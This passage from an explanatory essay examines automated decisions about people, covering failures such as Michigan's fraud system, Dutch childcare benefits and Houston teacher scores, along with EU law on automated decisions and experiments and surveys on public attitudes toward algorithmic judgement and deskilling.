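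Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to run without human oversight and falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reports that a state review found an error rate of 93% in the cases the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, in which the agency had, by May 2017, reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. The two reviews did not cover random samples of the same cases, so their results can't show how much a human check would have helped.

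Here the removal of human judgement caused more of the harm. A mismatch between two records may show that someone gave a wrong figure, but fraud also requires an intention to deceive. Someone has to find out why the figure was wrong, and no one discussed this with people who had moved house or misunderstood a question. The agency's staff later reversed thousands of findings, so they could still assess such cases. Michigan Public (2016) quotes Congressman Sander Levin, who called for a second look at every automated finding and described the system as "completely reckless". In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

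### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration kept humans involved, but the results were still disastrous. From 2013 it used a trained statistical model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error, and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that the reviewers had to look for a problem without knowing why an application had scored highly.

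The model selected which parents to check, but a separate repayment rule ruined families. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a mother had received €12,000 in benefit and could prove only €900 of a required €1,000 contribution, officials could demand the whole €12,000 back. They believed the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until 2019. Many parents came to officials' attention because investigators suspected their childcare agencies of fraud, not because the model had selected them. The investigators stopped payments to these families without first examining each case.

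A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The data protection authority also ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model probably made that discrimination more systematic, but a human official applying the same risk factors and repayment rule could have harmed any one family just as much. The officials could have recognised that €100 was a small shortfall, but they thought they had no power to act on it.

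### Teachers' scores in Houston

Houston's school district scored teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software used pupils' past test results to estimate how well they should do, then attributed any difference between that estimate and their actual results to their teacher. The district could use a low score as a reason to end a teacher's contract. A group of teachers sued, arguing that the scores unfairly deprived them of their constitutional rights (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022, *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*).

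The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also would not rerun the analysis to correct one teacher's result, because that could change other teachers' results. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go to trial but rejected their other claims. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently verify. The case never went to trial, so no court established how many scores were wrong or how many teachers had lost their jobs because of them.

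Houston's head teachers could presumably still recognise a good lesson, but nobody in the district could tell whether a score was right. The company held that knowledge, much as a software supplier did for the Finnish accounting firm. Houston is the only one of the four cases where the algorithm's secrecy was itself the main problem. In Robodebt, any outsider who knew that the department was using averaging could have found the flaw by hand.

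### Why failures are a poor guide to the average

Governments appoint royal commissions to investigate benefits programs that have gone wrong. If 95 of 100 benefits programs worked well and five failed badly, most of the published cases would describe the five. These cases therefore cannot show how often algorithmic decisions go wrong, or whether human officials would have done better overall. Under Australia's old manual process, officials left about 280,000 mismatches a year uninvestigated, and some of them must have been real overpayments.

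Case reports are better than experiments at showing how harm happens. They can trace a false debt from a tax record to a debt collector, which no experiment could ethically do. But inquiries depend on what officials disclose, as Glenn's shows. None of these four measured whether staff had become worse at their jobs, so they provide almost no evidence of deskilling, though they do provide good evidence that organisations took decisions away from capable people.

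### The right to a human decision in EU law

The European Union's main legal safeguard is Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The applicant with the three-year gap might therefore have a right to a recruiter's attention only after the program had rejected her.

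The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have someone click "approve" and call the decision human. European data protection regulators say in their guidelines that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from SCHUFA, which claimed it had made no decision, or from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a 2025 case about an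 Austrian credit agency, the court added that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

It is still unclear how strongly a lender or employer must rely on a score before the ruling applies. Counting how often they follow the score would be a poor test, because people often reach the same decision without seeing it, as the judge in Dane County did. A better test would be to examine cases where the person's own evidence contradicted the score.

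The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a human can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Centrelink's officers had lost some of these, and its hurried recruits had lacked some from the start. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but not a right to have a human decide.

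Orwat points out that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't settle who decides how many errors are acceptable. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027. A job applicant rejected in late 2026 may therefore have only the GDPR to rely on. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

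Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a clear route to a review, a plain-language notice that a decision was automated, published rules that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit such systems. It did not recommend a general right to a human decision, although it wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt's income averaging sooner than requiring a person to approve each debt. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

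### When the human only approves

The department could have added human approval to Robodebt at little cost. At two minutes each, the 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 would have taken about 26,000 hours, or the work of roughly fifteen full-time staff. The officer would have seen a person's reported income, the higher averaged income and the resulting debt. If the person had been out of work for half the year, the screen would not have shown it, so even a skilled and conscientious officer would have had little reason to refuse approval.

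This arrangement would have changed very little for the person in debt. Nobody would have asked for her side of the story, and an officer who approved thirty debts an hour probably could not have borne what Susienka calls the moral weight of each one. It would not have protected the officers' skill either, because they would have had no practice in working out what someone had actually earned and would rarely have learned which debts were false. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that many would also have stopped looking closely. Their signatures could still have made the process look safer to a court or a minister.

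Even talking to a human may not be enough. In December 2016 Ms H reached a compliance officer by phone and explained that she had left the job years before. She had already uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but by her account the officer said nothing could be done without payslips and a certificate from her old employer, a business that had since changed hands several times. She asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer itself. An officer would have done so under the old process, but she was told it was now her responsibility.

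## Experiments on how people react to being judged by an algorithm

The people in the documented cases had reason to be angry, whoever made the decisions. Ms H would probably have been just as angry with a clerk who demanded $5,874.53 that she did not owe. To find out whether people also mind that an algorithm made the decision, researchers need to compare it with the same decision made by a human. They usually do this in a vignette experiment, in which people read and rate a short description of a decision, with some details varied at random.

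For example, researchers could describe the applicant with the three-year gap to 1,000 people and ask how respectfully the company treated her. Half would read that a recruiter rejected her, and half that a program did. The researchers would assign the versions at random, so the two groups should be similar in age, politics and experience of looking for work. If people who read about the program gave clearly lower ratings, the difference in wording would be the only likely explanation. Real rejections are harder to compare, because companies that use hiring software may also be larger, reject more people and send colder emails.

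But readers can infer more from a word than the researchers intend. Someone who reads "a program" may assume that it makes more mistakes than a recruiter, or that the company wanted to save money, and may object to that more than to the program itself. The readers also only imagine being rejected.

### Being reduced to a percentage

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer refused someone, for instance, a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance. One participant said a decision was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". A third thought it might be unfair to compare a man with other people, because "he isn't the same person". These complaints are close to the philosophical objections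 about statistics and hearings.

The participant who disliked comparing people did approve of a loan refusal that came with advice, because the man learned that he would have succeeded if he had earned £2,000 more or asked for less. Another objected to the use of birthplace and gender because nobody chooses them. Some people already seem to think, as Jorgensen argues, that people should be able to avoid a bad prediction by acting differently.

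Binns and colleagues then tested four kinds of explanation online. Among 325 people who each saw one kind or none, the explanation made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. Another 65 people compared all four kinds for the same refusal, and they gave low ratings to explanations that described a similar past customer. In one example, an insurer told a driver about another customer with a similar record who later had an accident. People thought it fairer to explain what the customer would have to change to get a different result. But a computer made every decision in the study, so it cannot show whether people would have minded less if a bank manager had refused them a loan for the same reason.

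Other researchers have compared algorithms with humans. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) cites 2020 work by Newman and colleagues, who found that people often see automated hiring as unfair because it ignores context that is hard to quantify. In 2019, Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use medical care from AI, and that a major reason was that they feared it would neglect what was unique about them. The applicant with the three-year gap could make both complaints. However, both findings are about what people expect of a program, and don't show how much context a recruiter or doctor actually considers.

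### Dignity in medical decisions

*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) measured felt disrespect more directly. The 478 North American participants each read two or three vignettes in which they were the patient. In some, "a human healthcare professional" or "an AI healthcare app" examined their symptoms and either diagnosed a condition such as skin cancer or did not. In others, the professional or the app gave or refused them a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how dehumanising and how respectful the treatment was.

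| Decision | Dehumanising: human | Dehumanising: AI | Respectful: human | Respectful: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition diagnosed | 2.50 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| No condition diagnosed | 2.78 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.01 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

People found the app more dehumanising than the professional in every case, by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Even people who were given a kidney or ventilator by the app found it more dehumanising (3.31) than people who were refused one found the professional (3.01).

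The results for respect were weaker. The app scored lower than the human professional in all four cases, but with kidneys and ventilators the difference could be due to chance. In those two cases, what was decided mattered more than who decided it, since a refusal lowered the human professional's rating by about half a point.

The two measures may differ because of how the questions were worded. One statement about dehumanisation was that the decision-maker "is treating me as if I were an object". Someone could agree simply because software handles everything as data, without feeling insulted. One participant wrote, "Machine will treat anybody as a machine". The app's average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, so most people probably did not feel strongly. Some participants made the same complaint about humans. One who was refused by a human professional wrote of being "treated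 as a number in an equation".

All four studies came out before ChatGPT, and people might feel more respected by a chatbot that asks for their side of the story. One participant in Formosa and colleagues' study already thought the app was respectful because it had "asked me appropriate questions". But a machine that only seems to listen might annoy people more than one that doesn't seem to listen at all.

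### When people know how well each one performs

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described decisions about employment and unemployment to people in the United States. The decisions were identical except for whether a human or an algorithm had made them. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly, which the researchers call an "algorithmic penalty". Respondents thought it less fair, less transparent and more prone to error, but not consistently more biased. Non-Hispanic white respondents penalised it more heavily than minority respondents did on fairness, transparency and error.

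Respondents were slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's bad decision than over a human's, although critics worry that managers will use software to avoid blame. People's harsher reaction to algorithmic decisions also seems to rest partly on an assumption about how accurate algorithms are, which researchers can test by giving people figures on accuracy.

Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey of about 4,000 people by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch. Each person imagined facing one of four decisions, about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey assigned them a human or an algorithm to make the decision, gave them details such as each one's cost, speed and accuracy, and let them switch. When one had a high error rate and the other a low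 one, 74% chose the more accurate. When the survey gave no information about accuracy, 65% chose the human.

Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, which Bambauer and Risch take as a sign that panic about algorithms is overstated. But the share depended on what the algorithm offered: 61% chose it when it had a better price and 43% when the prices were equal. These average 52%, which suggests that the algorithm had the better price in about half the cases and the human in almost none. When the algorithm was neither cheaper nor faster, only 38% chose it. The survey therefore shows that many people will accept an algorithm in return for some advantage, but not that most prefer one.

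Bambauer and Risch also conclude that people want a human when more is at stake, because 56% chose a human for the traffic fine and 56.4% chose the algorithm for the gift card. The bank loan doesn't fit this explanation well, since 58.4% chose the algorithm for it even though a loan is surely more important than a gift card. People may care more about whether the decision involves a benefit or a punishment.

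Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, varied performance more systematically. They showed each of about 9,000 Americans ten pairs of imaginary decision-makers, who decided either whether to detain people awaiting trial or whether to approve bank loans. In the pretrial version, respondents saw how often mistaken releases led to crimes, and how often each decision-maker wrongly detained white and minority defendants. Some pairs consisted of a human and an algorithm, whose figures were equally good on average.

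People chose the human judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm, or about 54% of the time, and the human bank manager 4.3 points more often. But an algorithm whose decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower than the judge's would have been equally popular. People were also about 1.4 points more likely to choose a decision-maker whose wrongful detention rate was one point lower for both white and minority defendants, compared with 1.1 points for a one-point fall in the crime rate.

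The preference for humans may reflect expected performance more than concerns about dignity. About a third of respondents in the pretrial version believed that real algorithms are both fairer than humans and better at keeping crime down, and this group chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Those who believed the opposite chose the human 63% of the time. If most people thought it insulting for a machine to judge a defendant, however well it performed, even those who expected algorithms to perform better should have leaned towards the judge. Many respondents may have doubted the figures they were shown. However, they answered as members of the public, and a defendant might care less about the crime rate and more about whether the judge listened.

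In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), the communication scientist Gabi Schaap says earlier studies found so much hostility to algorithms because they often gave people an unfair choice, such as between a doctor with human empathy and a robot good at calculation. Schaap and two colleagues ran three experiments with 1,192 people in the UK, using matching descriptions of the human and the algorithm. An expert or an algorithm chose shares for participants to invest in, or someone for them to date. The researchers varied how good the expected result was and whether participants could refuse the decision.

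Four of the six comparisons between the expert and the algorithm showed no significant difference, and two showed a small preference for the expert. On a seven-point scale, people rated their acceptance of the choice of date 4.58 when an expert made it and 4.20 when an algorithm did. The quality of the match made more difference (4.96 for a good one, 3.82 for a poor one), and so did the right to refuse (4.87 with it, 3.93 without).

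Job applicants and prisoners cannot overrule the decision, so it would matter if people disliked algorithms only when they had no control. One of the investment experiments found this pattern. Without control, people accepted the expert more readily than the algorithm (5.07 compared with 4.29), but with control there was no clear difference. However, this was the only significant result among 18 tests of such combined effects, and about one in twenty would be significant by chance. Unlike an applicant, the participants also had the expert or algorithm working for them. AIhub's account describes people choosing between an expert and an algorithm, but each participant read about only one.

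### Sharing out scarce help

In a set of experiments on who should get scarce resources, such as kidneys, ventilators or school places, people valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred humans to decide. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. In other experiments, on priorities for limited healthcare, people switched to a program when it performed better than average or better than staff.

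Most of these studies compare an algorithm with human judgement, but institutions also use fixed rules and lotteries. Johnson and Zhang asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how a school should share out limited tutoring. Parents rated a predictive algorithm as fairer than a counsellor's judgement, parents' requests, standard rules or a lottery. The algorithm's lead was largest over the lottery, even though a lottery treats every child alike. Parents wanted the tutoring to go to the children who needed it most.

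Parents disagreed about what sort of knowledge the school should use. Richer, better-educated and more liberal parents tended to favour the algorithm because it was impersonal. Poorer and more conservative parents were more inclined to trust what counsellors and parents knew about a child. When the researchers then told parents that the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, most of those who had rated it as fairer opposed it. Low-income and less-educated parents, whose children had most to lose, opposed it most strongly.

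### Workers whom an algorithm assigned to a job

In February 2023, researchers ran a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. More than 1,500 American workers completed it. They filled in a survey and said which of two further jobs they wanted. One paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at "seeing the bigger picture", while the other paid $1. Three days later, the researchers told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had assessed them and assigned them to one of the jobs. In fact the researchers had assigned them at random, and everyone did the same work.

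Workers who believed that an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job than workers with a human boss. There was weaker evidence that they also made more mistakes. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But workers with a human boss made similar complaints, and one wrote that "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do".

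Some days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. Most had opposed this at the start, particularly for punishments. Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their views, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. Their views did change when they read experts' positive comments about AI, which some workers did as part of the job. This raised their support by about 0.04 points on a standardised scale, compared with an estimated effect of no more than 0.01 for the algorithmic boss.

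Treyger and colleagues, by contrast, found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical of them. Their result is only a correlation, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to remember that an algorithm was involved. But the field experiment tested one decision about $2, and losing a job or a benefit might change someone's politics even if losing $2 does not. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then new, so participants in the same experiment today would have far more experience of AI.

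### Why people object to algorithms and then choose them

Much of the conflict between these results comes from how little people know when researchers ask them. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. With no further information, a strong majority in every country preferred a human. A short description of the data behind the algorithm cut that majority by 11 percentage points, while a short description of the human's expertise raised it by only 3. People seem to assume that a human is competent and that an unfamiliar program is worse.

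Ignorance does not explain all the hostility to algorithms. Formosa and colleagues' participants found the app dehumanising even when it allocated the kidney to them. People can also choose an algorithm without liking what it does. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) describes an online experiment in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money. Worries about human bias did not explain this preference. But people were happier with the decisions when humans made them, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*

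These reactions are compatible. An applicant might choose the program because she thinks it gives her a better chance of an interview, and still resent it more than she would resent a recruiter if it turns her down. When she chooses, she compares likely results, but afterwards she also thinks about how the company treated her.

Real applicants seldom have the conditions that led people in these experiments to accept algorithms. The company does not publish the program's error rate, offer a recruiter as an alternative or let applicants refuse the result, and it keeps most of the savings. So evidence that people accept an accurate algorithm when they have a choice does not show that they accept the algorithms that already judge them.

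### Feeling respected and being respected

People's ratings are good evidence of how they feel, but can be a poor guide to how they were treated. Formosa and colleagues described the same procedure whether or not the patient got the kidney or ventilator, yet people thought a human professional had treated them less respectfully when they didn't get it. One participant who did get it wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". If respect depends on how the professional reached the decision, both groups of patients were treated with equal respect.

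Conversely, a parole board may listen to a prisoner for an hour, answer each of his arguments and refuse to release him. He may leave furious, although he has had the kind of hearing that Waldron thinks respect requires.

A company that cared only about applicants' feelings could therefore keep the program and have a recruiter sign the rejection emails. An applicant might feel better, but the company would be treating her worse than before, because it would also be deceiving her. Binns and colleagues similarly warn that explanations might make a decision seem fairer by exploiting people's cognitive biases.

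Feelings still matter, partly because feeling like an object is unpleasant and partly because people sometimes notice real mistreatment. In the field experiment, workers were happier with their assignment if they thought a person had made it, although no person or algorithm had assessed any of them. But some workers in both groups correctly complained that the decision-maker knew nothing about them.

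## What opinion surveys show

Experiments show how people react when researchers vary the description of a decision. To find out how many people in a country object to a particular use of algorithms, pollsters have to survey a representative sample. Pew did this in 2018, two years after it canvassed experts, whose answers represented only their own views.

### Four programs in 2018

In *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, Smith (2018) reports what 4,594 US adults thought of four programs that resembled software already in use. A personal finance score would use many kinds of data about people, not just financial data, to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and special deals. A parole score would compare prisoners with other people convicted of crimes. An interview program would analyse videos of job candidates and compare the candidates with successful employees. A résumé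 program would send a hiring manager only the applications that scored above a threshold, which is how the applicant with the three-year gap was rejected.

| Program | Unacceptable | Fair to the people judged | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score | 68% | 32% | 54% |
| Video interview analysis | 67% | 33% | 39% |
| Résumé screening | 57% | 43% | 47% |
| Parole risk score | 56% | 50% | 49% |

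Majorities rejected all four programs, but some opponents thought the program would work. For the finance score, 54% called it effective and 68% called it unacceptable. Because those figures add up to 122%, at least 22% of adults must have held both opinions, and a more accurate score would probably not have satisfied them. For the other three programs, the minimum overlap is only 4% to 6%. Most opponents of those programs may have objected because they expected bad decisions. That would fit Bansak and Paulson's experiment, in which people who believed that algorithms outperform humans tended to choose the algorithm.

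### Reasons in people's own words

Pew also asked people to explain their answers. Of the 57% of adults who found résumé screening unacceptable, 36% wrote that it takes the human element out of hiring, or about 21% of all adults. The corresponding share of all adults is much lower for two of the other programs.

| Program | Found it unacceptable | Of these, named the missing human | Share of all adults |
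|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | 57% | 36% | 21% |
| Video interview analysis | 67% | 16% | 11% |
| Parole risk score | 56% | 12% | 7% |

Respondents were least concerned about the lack of human involvement in parole, the gravest of the decisions. This may be because Pew Research Center described the parole and interview scores as helping someone to decide, whereas the résumé program rejected people before anyone had looked at them. "The best way to evaluate humans is with humans", wrote a 54-year-old man who responded to the survey question about résumé screening.

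Roughly half of the parole score's opponents, or about 28% of all adults, wrote that every individual is different or that the program left no room for people to change. A 46-year-old woman objected to "determining a person's future based on another person's choices". Philosophers make the same complaint about judging people by what others did. Survey answers of this kind were four times as common as complaints about the lack of human involvement. Counting only the answers that mentioned humans would therefore miss much of the worry that algorithms treat people as inputs.

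Supporters of the programs also made arguments that philosophers have made. A 71-year-old man thought the parole score changed nothing because prison officials "have been doing this for hundreds of years already", as the imaginary official did when estimating a 30% risk from memory. A 65-year-old woman defended résumé screening by asking, "Have you ever tried to sort through hundreds of applications?" Among people who accepted résumé screening, 19% mentioned that it would save time and money, and another 19% thought it would be more accurate than reading résumés by hand.

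Unprompted answers understate how many people share a concern. Someone with three objections may write down only one, and people who found a program acceptable explained why they accepted it, so the survey didn't record any regret they had about the absence of a human. A later Pew survey of 5,023 adults suggests how large the difference can be. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of adults rated the risks of AI as high. When asked why, 27% of this group, or about 15% of all adults, mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections. When Pew asked directly, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own.

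The two questions were not about exactly the same thing, and asking people directly about a worry can also suggest it to them. Still, the 21% who mentioned the lack of human involvement in hiring without being prompted are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many people care about it.

### Differences between racial groups

Black Americans viewed the finance score more favourably than white Americans did, but the parole score less favourably. Some 45% of black adults and 47% of Hispanic adults thought the finance score would be fair to consumers, compared with 25% of white adults. On parole, 61% of black adults thought the score would be unfair to prisoners, compared with 49% of white adults and 38% of Hispanic adults.

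These answers don't suggest a general trust or distrust of algorithms. People may have compared each program with the system it would replace. Someone whom banks have turned down because of a limited credit history might welcome a score that uses other information, but expect a parole score to repeat the bias in the police records it is based on. Pew did not test this explanation, and it does not easily explain why Hispanic adults were the least likely to call the parole score unfair.

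### Hiring in 2023

Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (April 2023) reports that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire, and only 7% were in favour. Far fewer (41%) opposed using AI to review applications, while 28% favoured it and 30% were unsure.

That distinction would do little to help the applicant with the three-year gap, because the program's review ended her application. Some people who accept a program that "reviews" applications may not have realised that it can reject most of them by itself.

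Opposition to résumé screening was 57% in Pew's 2018 survey and 41% in its 2023 survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In 2018 nearly everyone called the screening either acceptable or unacceptable, while in 2023 almost a third chose "not sure". Pew also described a particular program with a threshold score in 2018, but asked more generally about AI in 2023. Either change could have moved the figure by many points without anyone changing their mind.

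In the 2023 survey, 47% expected AI to be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% expected it to be worse. But 44% thought it would be worse at seeing potential in someone who did not perfectly fit the job description, and 17% thought it would be better. Both opinions could be right about the same program. For example, a program that deducts points for every career gap treats all applicants alike, and so misses a good accountant who spent three years looking after her father.

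Two-thirds of adults (66%) said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Of those, 44% (about 29% of all adults) gave reasons to do with the human side of hiring. One man in his forties wrote that to AI, "I'm not a person, just a series of keywords". Among the 32% who would apply, the most common reason was that AI might be fairer or less biased.

Some of those willing to apply were not enthusiastic. A woman in her twenties said she would apply because she would need the job: "It's not like I have much of a choice." On Kleingeld's reading, whether someone is being used merely as a means depends on whether they actually consent. If most people would rather avoid such employers but apply anyway, an application is weak evidence that they consent to the software.

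### Who should make the final decision?

By 2026 far more Americans had used AI, but most still did not want it to make decisions about people unsupervised. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and on 1 August. According to their report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% opposed any use of AI.

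More people would let AI assist, with 34% allowing it in hiring and 26% in parole decisions. The Rutgers sample came from online panels and was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the US population on characteristics such as age, education and region. People who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. That makes the 72% less certain, but it would hardly explain why so few people wanted AI to make the final decision.

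Many people want a human involved even if the human does not improve the decision. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of those surveyed, 81% chose a combination of the two, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. Yet in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when AI was better than people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Most respondents probably assumed that a second opinion could only help. Some may have wanted a doctor for reasons other than accuracy, such as to have someone explain the result, but the question did not separate these motives.

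Attitudes also vary within health care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Respondents were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides health insurance claims. Both tasks involve processing information, but a translator works for the patient, while an insurer may save money by refusing a claim. Some of the 2016 experts similarly complained that companies commission algorithms for profit.

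Public opinion would not necessarily have prevented the documented failures. In the 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 70% of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, compared with 33% for choosing juries. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all used automated systems to look for fraud, errors or overpayments in benefits. The question's wording did not cover false accusations or whether a human would check each case. Respondents may have pictured software that catches criminals rather than a false debt like Ms H's.

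These polls describe Americans, and people elsewhere have different courts, benefits and experiences of automation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, compiles surveys covering more than thirty countries, with international comparisons on subjects such as general feelings about AI, its effect on jobs and trust in institutions. People can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still want a human judge, so these comparisons are a poor substitute for questions about particular decisions. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch asked such questions in their six-country study, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human when they knew nothing else about either option.

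### What people expect AI to do to judgement

Most surveys about judgement ask people to predict what will happen to others. In the 2025 Pew survey, 40% of adults thought that increased use of AI would make people worse at making difficult decisions, and 19% thought it would make them better. Opinion on problem-solving was more evenly divided, with 38% expecting people to get worse and 29% better.

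The question, like the one in Elon's canvassing of experts, did not specify whether to picture people using AI or working without it. On difficult decisions, 20% of respondents expected no change and another 20% were not sure.

Young adults, who use AI more, were also more worried that it would make people worse at doing things on their own. Among those under 30, 57% were extremely or very concerned about this, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. Young people could be more worried because they have noticed their own skills slipping, or because they had heard more about AI. Pew asked about people in general, so the answers don't show which.

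Frequent users were more optimistic in another survey, from December 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports that 46% of daily users expected AI to make people better at solving problems and 39% expected it to make them better at making decisions. Experience may have reassured these users, or people who were already optimistic may have become daily users. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

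### What users say about themselves

Some pollsters have asked people about their own habits, which people know better than they can predict humanity's future. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of US adults. Among those who used chatbots and similar tools, 51% said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using them, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

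These answers are evidence that many users hand over mental work and feel uneasy about it, but not that anyone has lost a skill. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday may feel lazy and still be able to plan one. The recruiter who takes shortcuts with 400 applications might have done the same when applications were on paper.

In a poll of 1,501 U.S. adults by the Washington AI Network and Morning Consult, 58% of heavy users said they had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). This may be over-reliance, but to measure that, researchers would need to know how often the advice was wrong and whether a check would have caught the errors.

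### Are doctors and nurses worried about their own skills?

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses said they worry about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The polling company Ipsos questioned 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients for the report over four days in March. These are the best-known figures about deskilling from 2026. Scientific American cited them in its article on the Polish colonoscopy study and suggested that the fear might be justified.

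Even if the doctors and nurses had been chosen at random, samples this small would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for the doctors' figure and about 7 for the nurses'. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Ipsos recruited all of them through online panels. Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in what clinicians think of rival AI tools.

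The wording of the Wolters Kluwer survey question matters more than the sample. Wolters Kluwer asked how concerned people were about "deskilling", which a doctor could take to mean a danger to the whole profession. Of the patients surveyed, 68% said they were concerned too, and they were presumably not thinking of their own clinical skills. Describing the result as doctors' fear of losing "their skills" makes it sound more personal than the question was.

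The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) separates these meanings. In January and early February, 1,163 doctors told the association how concerned they were that AI tools would lead three groups of people to lose skills. The table shows the share who chose 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Loss of skills in... | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and junior doctors in training | 70% |
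| Colleagues | 40% |
| The doctor answering | 28% |

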